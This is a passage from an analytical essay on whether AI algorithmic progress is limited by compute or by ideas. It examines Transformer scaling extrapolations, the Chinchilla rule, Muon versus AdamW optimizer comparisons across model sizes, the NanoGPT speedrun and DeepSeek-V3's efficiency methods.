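The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP for Transformers and below 10^17 for LSTMs, so an estimate for 10^23 extrapolates by at least five orders of magnitude. Of the estimated 14,000-fold gain, a factor of 26 comes from the measured range. The remaining factor of about 540 depends on the assumption that the two trend lines stay straight beyond it. The largest models of 2025 used at least 100 times as much compute as 10^23 FLOP.

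Small errors in the slopes have a large effect over such a distance. In a sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues started from a revised total of 3,360× for 2023, about half the earlier figure. When they changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction and kept the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they changed the slope without holding that point fixed, the total ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×.

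The size of the gain also depends on which model is trained on 10^23 FLOP. With the fitted values in the table, a Transformer trained on 10^23 FLOP matches an LSTM trained on roughly 8,000 times as much. But an LSTM trained on 10^23 FLOP uses only about 650 times as much compute as the Transformer that matches it. Both figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and it is not always clear which one an estimate of algorithmic progress uses.

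The LSTM may also have had worse training settings. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs. In one check, Gundlach and colleagues lowered an LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9 by switching off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training. On the LSTM's fitted curve, the same improvement would take about eight times more compute. If changing other settings helped large LSTMs as much, part of the Transformer's growing advantage would disappear.

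Earlier research does not settle whether the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In 2021, Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers for speech improve faster with scale than LSTMs do, but in 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference between Transformers and models that combined the two designs. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. A larger test would be affordable. At the prices in the section on company spending, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,200, though an LSTM would probably use the chips less efficiently.

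If the growing gap is real, Gundlach and colleagues point out, measured progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. They imagine developers who keep building the same modern Transformer with ever more compute. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but does not rise at all when measured against ordinary Transformers, because the algorithm has not changed. An analyst using the first comparison would credit better algorithms for a gain that came from using more compute.

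This is a serious argument that compute matters, but it concerns training compute more than experiment compute. Scale also can't be the whole explanation. Epoch AI notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year with little growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains that more easily.

### The Chinchilla rule

The second large gain in the breakdown came from a change in how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. For ten times the compute, their formula gives a model 5.4 times as large, trained on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow about equally, each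 by a factor of roughly 3.2 for the same increase in compute. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to demonstrate it.

The two recommendations can be compared using the loss formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L = 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 + 1.69

With 10^23 FLOP, the older rule gives a model of about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens of text, for a loss of 2.12. The best split under this formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, for a loss of 2.00. The usual rule of thumb, 20 tokens for each parameter, gives 29 billion parameters and 580 billion tokens, with nearly the same loss. A developer who split the compute well would reach a loss of 2.12 with a seventh as much.

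Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for this saving at any budget. It gives the following results.

| Compute for the run | Saving from the better split |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^21 FLOP | 1.8× |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3× |

At 10^19 FLOP the rules do equally well, so a laboratory that compared them only at that size would have seen no reason to switch, as we would expect if the selection claim is true. However, later researchers found several causes for the older rule's error. Kaplan and colleagues had used small models, but they had also left some parameters out of their count and used the same warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, for models of every size. More careful analysis might have corrected the last two errors without larger runs.

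### Where researchers find a method and where it pays

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call inventions "compute-dependent" if their gains grow with scale and "compute-independent" if not. They estimated the gains from published results, then tested some of the inventions on models of about 50 and 110 million parameters.

| Invention | Classification | Gain from published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
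|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20× to 50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7× to 11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8× to 7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention reduces how much information a model stores about earlier tokens. Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside the model.

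Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from compute-dependent inventions, but their experiments support this only weakly. Neither of the compute-dependent inventions they tested produced a gain above 1 at either model size, so the results show only a shrinking disadvantage. The reported losses also conflict with the reported gains. In the larger model, both inventions ended with a lower loss than the baseline, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. The supposedly compute-independent inventions also helped less in the larger model. Rotary encoding, layer normalisation and FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, together gave a gain of 3.5× in the small model but only 1.8× in the larger one.

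Their 7× to 11× gain for the mixture of experts is also far above the 2× from Gundlach and colleagues. The upper end comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, two models that differ in many other ways.

A more basic objection is that researchers first found the Transformer, the mixture of experts and multi-query attention in experiments of about 10^19 FLOP or less. The estimate of 20× to 50× for the Transformer comes from small runs. In the original paper's translation tests, a Transformer trained with 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP did as well as another model trained with 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP, and a larger Transformer trained with 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP did about as well as a group of models trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. On one H100 at full speed, training would take about 55 minutes for the smaller Transformer and a little over six hours for the larger one.

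These results are also a rough check on the extrapolation. If the Transformer's advantage grew with the 0.42 power of compute, it should have been about 180× and 410× in those two runs. The measured values were 23× and 52×. The comparison is imperfect because the task was translation and at least one of the other models was not an LSTM, but the gap is a reason to suspect that 14,000 is too high.

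The compute researchers need to find a method can thus be very different from the compute they need to show that it works, or from the scale at which it saves the most. Multi-query attention, for example, makes little difference to the compute needed for training but speeds up text generation. In the original experiments, it cut the time per token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The saving matters most for big models and long texts, because they have the most information to store. But an engineer can calculate the reduction in memory from the design, without training a large model.

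Small runs were enough to find the Transformer and show that it worked for translation, but not to show that it would keep improving with a thousand or a million times more compute. The Chinchilla rule is harder to find with small runs, since a single comparison at 10^19 FLOP shows no benefit. A researcher would need runs at several sizes and a fit good enough to show that the two rules give different results with more compute.

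Sanderson and colleagues define a compute-dependent invention by the scale at which its benefits are largest, but acknowledge that researchers may often discover it in small experiments. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, went further in an Epoch AI newsletter, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He wrote that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The history of the Transformer contradicts his claim about development.

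He also reports an objection from Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI progress. Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer runs are now at the frontier. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed. Leading developers may run an experiment on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is small next to GPT-4's training run but more than most independent researchers can use. Such experiments may be large enough to reveal a gain that grows with scale. If he is right, a developer needs a lot of compute to search for new methods, though much less per idea than a full frontier run takes.

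Most discoveries are much less valuable than the Transformer. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. Matching one 10× gain takes about 13 gains of 1.2×, even if their effects multiply fully, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they do not. A 1.2× gain is also easier to miss in a noisy test. Compute for many repeated trials may therefore matter more for routine improvements than it did for the Transformer.

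### Sutskever's case that ideas are scarce

Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), used this history in November 2025 to argue that compute no longer limits research as it once did. In an interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In his account, companies in the age of scaling had a pre-training recipe that reliably improved with more compute and data, so investing in it was much less risky than paying researchers to look for something new. He said everyone then did the same thing, which left "more companies than ideas".

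Sutskever agrees that compute was once the bottleneck. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could give only tiny demonstrations, which convinced no one. He thinks computers have since become large enough to prove most ideas. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that made neural networks popular in 2012, used two GPUs. No experiment in the Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he equates to about two of today's. He said o1's reasoning training was arguably not the most compute-intensive project in the world. More compute still helps a company build the best system, he said, especially when all its competitors use the same methods.

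Patel replied that the Transformer did not become famous at once. People adopted it as they saw it work with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, could tell the next Transformer from an idea that would fail at scale.

The answer depends on how large a test must be to be informative. The following costs for 50 tests assume that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $22 million.

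| Size of each test | Cost of 50 tests |
|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | about $1,100 |
| 10^23 FLOP | about $11 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | about $1.1 billion |

SSI had raised $3 billion, so it could easily afford the first two rows. It could also afford the third, but that would use more than a third of the money and leave little room for failed runs or second attempts. Sutskever said that SSI had enough compute to convince itself and others that its approach was correct. He argued that its rivals' advantage in research was smaller than their budgets suggested, because they needed most of their compute to serve customers and divided the rest among many products and projects. Patel answered that OpenAI alone reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had ever raised.

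Sutskever had an interest in the answer, since he was asking investors to back a company with less compute than its rivals. His GPU counts also omit failed trials, as Barnett's survey does, and his remark about o1 omits the compute used to train its base model. Still, his examples make it hard to argue that only the richest laboratory could have discovered these methods. They are less helpful on Patel's question, because we already know which ideas from 2012 and 2017 succeeded.

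### OpenAI's pre-training figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports how well OpenAI's base models predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes the measure as a common yardstick for safety rules. The figures are log-perplexity, another name for the loss used above. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

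OpenAI tested 13 models on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

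In the slow period, the loss fell by only 0.022 a year. At that rate, it would take more than three and a half years to match the 0.08 improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI's base models therefore seem to have improved little on this test between GPT-4 and early 2026, while its products improved a great deal, presumably through post-training.

We can't tell from the loss alone how much of the recent fall came from more compute and how much from better methods. The table shows how much more compute it would take to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 without changing the method. It uses the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues (0.154) and Gundlach and colleagues (0.093) found for web text, and two guesses at the unavoidable loss on OpenAI's code.

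| Unavoidable loss | Exponent 0.154 | Exponent 0.093 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | 7× |
| 0.5 | 19× | 130× |

Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.2-fold a year, or 74-fold over three years. If OpenAI's largest runs grew that fast, compute could explain the whole improvement in three of the four cases. If they grew much more slowly, better methods or data must account for most of it. The test text adds some uncertainty, because a model trained on more code would score better on it without improving as much at other things.

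In a footnote reported by The Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Because this explanation groups research with compute, it doesn't show which was scarcer. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus of METR, who welcomed the figures because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it.

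Pachocki himself expects ideas to matter a great deal. He writes that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI researchers could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pre-training as soon as 2027. If good ideas can go unnoticed for years at a company with OpenAI's budget, progress was limited by more than compute.

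## Whether small experiments predict what works in large models

The selection claim depends on how often small experiments rank methods differently from large ones. Some of the best public evidence concerns optimizers, the rules that update a model's weights after each batch of training text. Researchers can swap one optimizer for another without changing the model or the data, then repeat the comparison at several model sizes. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models, and its main challenger is Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024.

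### How Muon differs from AdamW

After each batch, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction in which each weight should move to lower the loss. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v), and changes the weight w like this:

new w = w − η × m ÷ (√v + ε) − η × λ × w

Here η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and λ is the weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. Dividing by √v makes steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. AdamW treats each weight separately.

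Muon updates a whole matrix of weights together. Any matrix breaks down into a set of directions, each with a strength (its singular value). A few strong directions can dominate an ordinary update, so Muon makes the strengths roughly equal. Doing this exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then uses matrix multiplications to apply this formula to every strength s five times:

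s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

Strengths of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up at about 0.7, so a direction that was 100 times weaker than another becomes about as strong. Muon updates only the matrices inside the model's layers, and AdamW still updates the rest.

### From the NanoGPT speedrun to Kimi K2

The Muon optimizer came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. Contestants start from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and use eight H100s. In May 2024, reaching that loss took 45 minutes, or six chip-hours, so a trial cost about $12 at $2 per chip-hour. Muon set the third record and cut the time by a factor of 1.35, according to *Muon optimizer*, the page that accompanies its code.

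The Chinese company Moonshot AI then tried Muon on a much larger model, Moonlight. The model, described in *MuonAll* (2025), has 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Training it took about 10^23 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times what eight H100s can perform in 45 minutes.

*AdaMuon* (2025) explains two changes that Muon needed first. The weights could grow too large for the 16-bit number format used in training, so Moonshot added weight decay. Muon and AdamW also needed separate learning rates, because their updates differed in size. When all the strengths in an m × n update matrix equal 1, a typical entry is 1 ÷ √max(m, n). That is 0.016 for a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix and 0.008 for a 4,000 × 16,000 one, so Muon's change to each weight shrinks as the model gets wider. Moonshot multiplied the update by 0.2 × √max(m, n), which makes a typical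 entry 0.2 at any width, about the same as AdamW's.

Moonshot used the same factor for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that it released in July 2025 and trained with a Muon variant called MuonClip. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 also used Muon, and its report, *GLM-4.5* (2025), cites both the original work and Moonshot's. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 uses a factor of 0.18. PyTorch, a standard library for training models, now includes Moonshot's version as an option, so developers can reuse the learning rate and weight decay they tuned for AdamW.

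Moonshot also had some luck. *Dion3* (2026) points out that the training software of the time stored data in a way that suited Muon, and that later releases stopped doing so. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts made up mostly of small matrices, which kept Muon's extra calculations manageable, and Moonshot divided the model among chips in a way that spread those calculations out. A developer with a different design could have had more trouble. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of 0.5% for Muon on a model like Meta's Llama 3, with 405 billion parameters, but explains that the real overhead would be higher because existing software makes many chips repeat the same work.

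Trials that each used a few dollars of compute were therefore enough to find Muon, but not to make it work in a large model. The fixes are short formulas. Moonshot needed the larger runs mainly to see which problems appeared and to confirm that the fixes worked.

### AdamW against ten alternatives

Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many claimed speedups like this came from badly tuned baselines. They found that changing only the learning rate in the GPT-3 paper's widely copied recipe could double AdamW's speed on a model with 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimizer is also unfair, because the best settings differ. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for the optimizer Lion.

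Their study compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on one to eight times the amount of text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They tuned the optimizers in three phases:

1. In six settings with smaller models, they varied one training setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until nothing helped.
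2. They identified the training settings whose best values change with scale, and retuned only those in six further cases.
3. They fitted formulas to these best values and used them to choose the settings for the largest model.

To check the third phase, the researchers fully tuned AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best loss from that tuning.

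An optimizer's speedup here is the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the optimizer used. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and the other optimizers that work on whole matrices were about 1.3 times as fast in the smaller models, but Muon's advantage fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon was no better than NAdamW, a slight modification of AdamW, and it did not improve the average score on ordinary benchmarks (66.98 for Muon and 67.15 for AdamW).

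The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best with up to four times the Chinchilla amount, but the optimizers Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times or more. Rankings could change late in a run, as the learning rate fell, so a developer that stops every trial early to save compute can pick the wrong optimizer. To choose correctly, a developer has to run trials with the same ratio of text to parameters as the planned run, and at close to its size.

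### How many sizes it takes to see a reversal

Wen and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 runs for each of the two main optimizers:

AdamW: L = 21.43 ÷ N^0.1555 + 276.4 ÷ D^0.2804 + 1.732

Muon: L = 32.75 ÷ N^0.1864 + 59.02 ÷ D^0.2074 + 1.806

The curves predict that Muon, which is clearly better in small models, becomes slightly worse at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of text (20 tokens per parameter).

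Suppose a researcher does not know these curves and measures only Muon's lead (AdamW's loss minus Muon's), one model size at a time. Measurements at two sizes would fit at least two trends. The lead might fall by a fixed amount each time the model grows tenfold, or it might shrink by a fixed factor each time and never reach zero.

| Parameters | Lead on the fitted curves | Projection: fixed amount | Projection: fixed factor | Cost of one run |
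|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 0.068 | – | – | $5 |
| 300 million | 0.043 | – | – | $24 |
| 520 million | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.031 | $73 |
| 1.2 billion | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.020 | $390 |
| 7 billion | −0.002 | −0.053 | 0.007 | $13,000 |
| 70 billion | −0.014 | −0.123 | 0.002 | $1.3 million |

The costs assume 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, as in the section on company spending.

If the researcher tests only one size, they pick Muon and have no reason to doubt the choice. A second size shows that the lead is shrinking but not whether it will disappear. A third hardly helps, because the two projections differ by only 0.005 at 520 million parameters, and the fitted curves typically miss the measured losses by 0.003 to 0.005. A fourth rules out the fixed-amount projection but doesn't settle whether the methods ever swap places, since the fixed-factor projection and the fitted curves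 differ by only 0.009 at 7 billion parameters. In this example, the researcher needs at least five sizes to see the reversal, and even then it is smaller than the error. A sixth run, ten times larger again, would make the reversal fairly clear.

Choosing the wrong method does little harm near the crossing point, where the two are almost equal, but it does more harm further away. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute. At that rate, the difference of 0.014 at 70 billion parameters would be worth about 13% of the run's compute.

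The table gives the cost of single runs with well-chosen settings. Tuning the settings with a hundred runs at 7 billion parameters would cost about $1.3 million, as much as one run at 70 billion. This expense is why Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings as well as the loss, and why disagreements about the right settings are hard to resolve.

### Whether Muon's lead really shrinks

Qiu and colleagues ran a similar comparison three months later and found no such decline. They trained models with 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much compute as Muon at every size. The main difference was how they adjusted the learning rate and weight decay as the models grew. When they instead kept both constant for Muon, its advantage quickly disappeared. When they reduced both in proportion to the model's width, a rule that works for AdamW, the advantage fell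 below 1.1 times in the largest model.

Weight decay may explain the disagreement. At every step, AdamW shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient, λ. AdamW needs a lower learning rate in a wider model, so its decay falls automatically. Muon's best learning rate inside the layers stays about the same, so researchers have to lower λ themselves. Wen and colleagues had concluded from their smaller models that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning with scale. They treated a setting as stable if one value came within 0.0064 of the best loss in every case, which is large compared with a lead of 0.016.

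If this explanation is right, a small test was misleading about the settings rather than the optimizer. A laboratory that scaled Muon with the wrong rule would still have rejected it. Qiu and colleagues also consider Moonshot's rule for matching AdamW's updates incorrect, but Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with that rule, so an imperfect rule doesn't always lead a laboratory to reject a method.

Larger tests mostly favour Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimizers on two mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion and 8 billion active parameters, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 36 times the compute of Wen and colleagues' largest run. Muon matched or beat AdamW on both models. Muon also kept improving as batches got larger, while AdamW did not. This matters for very large runs because larger batches let developers use more chips at once. The predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters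 did not appear, but these models trained on far more text per parameter than the prediction assumed.

Other results are less favourable to Muon. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) found that Muon's lead in pre-training shrinks as models grow if the number of tokens per parameter stays the same. After fine-tuning, models trained with AdamW could overtake those trained with Muon, and in larger models this took fewer pre-training tokens per parameter. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generation models at four sizes, from 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. At every size, Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps, but its steps took longer, and AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

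The answer depends partly on whether researchers measure tokens, hours, or quality after fine-tuning. A speedrun measures only the time taken to reach a fixed loss on eight chips. Muon's success there was a good reason to test it further, but it could not show whether a company should use it.

Small tests can also exaggerate a method's advantage while hiding that it grows with model size. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed a version of Muon whose weight decay falls faster than usual as the learning rate falls. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) found that about 90% of the reported advantage vanished at small scale once ordinary Muon was tuned as carefully. The remaining advantage rose from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as the models grew eightfold. A researcher who saw only the small, fair comparison might have dropped the method.

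### Testing in steps

To deal with this, developers tune the old method and each promising new one on a small model, repeat the comparison on larger models, and fit a curve to each method's results. They then use the curves to predict the results at the next size, and train models of that size to check the prediction before going further. A curve with three unknowns, such as the one for LSTMs and Transformers, can pass exactly through any three suitable points, so testing it takes at least a fourth.

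Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pre-training for GPT-4.5 according to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training*, remarked that many changes look good at small scale and fail at large scale. His remark comes from testing changes at increasing scale. Timewell, which summarised a video discussion with the team, reports that OpenAI began large trial runs about a year before the real one. The team started from GPT-4's configuration, which it knew to be stable, and added new elements one by one to check that each kept helping as the scale grew. The summary does not include a failure rate, and OpenAI has not published the failed changes, so outsiders cannot tell how many were bad ideas and how many needed different settings.

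Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google, gave Patel a similar account. He said researchers have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is deciding which to pursue on imperfect evidence, because a trend may not hold at the next model size. He thought a developer also had to keep training big models during its research, since methods improved only on small models might not work on large ones.

The largest tests use most of the compute. Suppose a developer planning a final run of 10^25 FLOP has 50 ideas to test at 10^20, 10^21, 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP. Testing every idea at every size would take 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, more than half as much as the final run. If the developer instead drops about half of the ideas after each size, testing 50, then 25, 12 and 6, the total is 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7.5% of the final run.

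Dropping ideas after small experiments saves a lot of compute, but it also discards ideas that help only in large models. A developer with more compute can keep testing more ideas for longer. This supports the claim that compute affects which methods are selected, though the size of the advantage depends on how many good ideas do poorly in small experiments.

Researchers can sometimes learn useful things from a small model besides its loss. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) measured the strengths of the directions in Muon's running averages in models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These strengths changed smoothly with model size, and the paper uses the trend to choose how accurately Muon should calculate its updates in each layer of a much larger model. Researchers may need fewer expensive tests when they understand why a method depends on size.

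### What 36 innovations cost

Half of the 36 pre-training innovations in Barnett's survey would have been possible under a strict compute cap. The survey also shows which kinds of research need the most compute. Nine of the innovations used a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these were better ways to carry out the same calculation, so researchers could check them without training a full model. Some still needed a lot of hardware at once. One method for dividing a model among chips briefly used the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

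At the high end, seven innovations used more than 10^23 FLOP each, and all date from 2022 or later. They include the Chinchilla rule, training with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts and attention designs, and training a model to predict several tokens at once. The most compute-intensive took 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $870,000 at the prices used above. A university would struggle to pay that, but it is a few per cent of the cost of a frontier run.

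Barnett thinks his count overstates the harm a cap would do, because researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop bad ones sooner and choose different problems. But the count can also leave out substantial harm, as it does with Muon, which is not on his list. Each speedrun trial used at most about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so Muon's first successes would fit easily under a cap set at GPT-2's training compute. But Moonlight, the model that made Muon credible for large-scale training, took about 50 times the compute that cap would allow.

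Barnett calculates that if compute requirements keep growing, the median innovation that uses more than negligible compute will take 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. The price of a given level of chip performance falls by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so this growth reflects larger budgets as well as better hardware. But researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it, so the growth does not prove that new ideas need it.

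### What the speedrun's records show

The speedrun is an unusually complete record of progress with small experiments. METR's April 2026 review found that 36 contributors had submitted 77 records by March, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This 31-fold speedup brought the cost of a trial down to about 40 cents.

METR used Claude Code to help sort the records by how original they were. Simple and moderately difficult changes, such as adopting a newly released software library, together made training about 21 times faster. Ideas taken directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions. Contestants seem to have used up the known ideas first and then had to find their own.

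In four records, an AI agent shares credit with a person. METR judged all four fairly shallow, but no shallower than many recent human records. One agent found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months.

METR gives four cautions about this evidence. An agent may have seen the relevant ideas in its training data. The records include only attempts that worked, so nobody knows how many trials or how much compute each success took. The ideas that help train a model with 124 million parameters are probably different from those that help train one with more than 100 billion. And pre-training is only one part of AI research, so faster progress in pre-training may not speed up AI research as a whole by the same amount.

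The second and third cautions apply equally to people. If a contestant needed 1,000 trials to find an improvement, the search would have cost $12,000 at the contest's original speed and $400 at its latest. Progress on the contest has therefore made further search much cheaper, so people without a large budget can try many ideas. Muon clearly transferred to large models, but METR's review does not track whether the ideas behind the 77 records did, so it cannot establish how often a winning idea transfers.

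### Which methods can be found cheaply

Methods that do the same calculation faster are among those that take the least compute to find, because researchers can check the result directly. Testing them may still require many chips for a short time if the speedup comes from coordinating those chips. Methods with large gains that already appear in small models, such as the Transformer and, more modestly, Muon, also take little compute to find. Both attracted attention without a frontier budget, although other teams had to spend far more to learn how well they scaled.

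Small gains are harder to measure. A change that saves 10% of compute may lower the loss by only about 0.5%, so a slightly wrong learning rate can hide the gain or produce a false one of the same size. If the gain stays constant as models grow, researchers can find it with small models, but they need careful tuning and repeated runs, which take labour as well as compute. If the gain changes with scale, they also need to test several model sizes, and the largest takes more compute than all the others combined.

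Methods that work only when the base model is already capable enough, such as reinforcement learning on reasoning traces, are the least suited to a search that uses little compute, unless someone else has released a good enough base model. A small laboratory can therefore invent many kinds of method, but it often has to rely on a richer one to find out which of them matter at the frontier.

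## Companies that kept up with less compute, and companies that fell behind with more

If small laboratories depend on richer ones to find out which methods matter, companies with much less compute should trail the leaders. US export controls allow a rough test of this. Since October 2022 they have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers have less compute than American ones partly for a reason unrelated to the quality of their researchers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

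The export controls are not a proper experiment, because the Chinese and American companies differ in more than compute and can learn from each other. MiniMax and Z.ai would have had smaller budgets than Anthropic even without the controls. The controls also left Chinese companies with ways to get compute. Nvidia designed new chips that complied with the rules. One of them, the H800, exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 but does most AI calculations just as fast. Nvidia sold it in China until the US tightened the rules in October 2023. Chinese companies can still rent chips through the cloud or buy smuggled ones. They can also read American papers and use American models. If they stay close to the frontier, it may be because compute matters little, because they have more of it than the rules were meant to allow, or because they benefit from compute that American companies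 paid for.

### DeepSeek-V3

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, whose base model it later used for R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training, or $5.576 million at $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, or less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier and reported about 30.84 million H100-hours for it, eleven times V3's total. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 beat the other open models, including Llama.

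Nearly all of the saving comes from DeepSeek-V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so by the 6 × N × D rule Llama needed about eleven times as many FLOP. It also took about eleven times as many chip-hours, so both companies got roughly 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP from each chip-hour.

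DeepSeek needed a lot of engineering to get that much work out of the H800. It spread the experts over many machines, so the chips constantly had to send each other data over slow links. It wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that sends the data for one part of a batch while the chips calculate another part. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and are faster for the chips to multiply.

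A mixture of experts also works badly if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, because the others learn little and their chips sit idle. The usual remedy is to add a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only which experts are chosen. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 for a token and expert B scores 0.57. If overloading has lowered A's bias to −0.05, its adjusted score is 0.55, so B ranks higher.

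Another of DeepSeek's inventions, multi-head latent attention, reduces the memory a model uses while generating text. A Transformer normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. DeepSeek's version stores one short compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this cuts the stored data by up to 93.3%. Storing less data makes it cheaper to serve customers and to generate the long traces needed for reinforcement learning.

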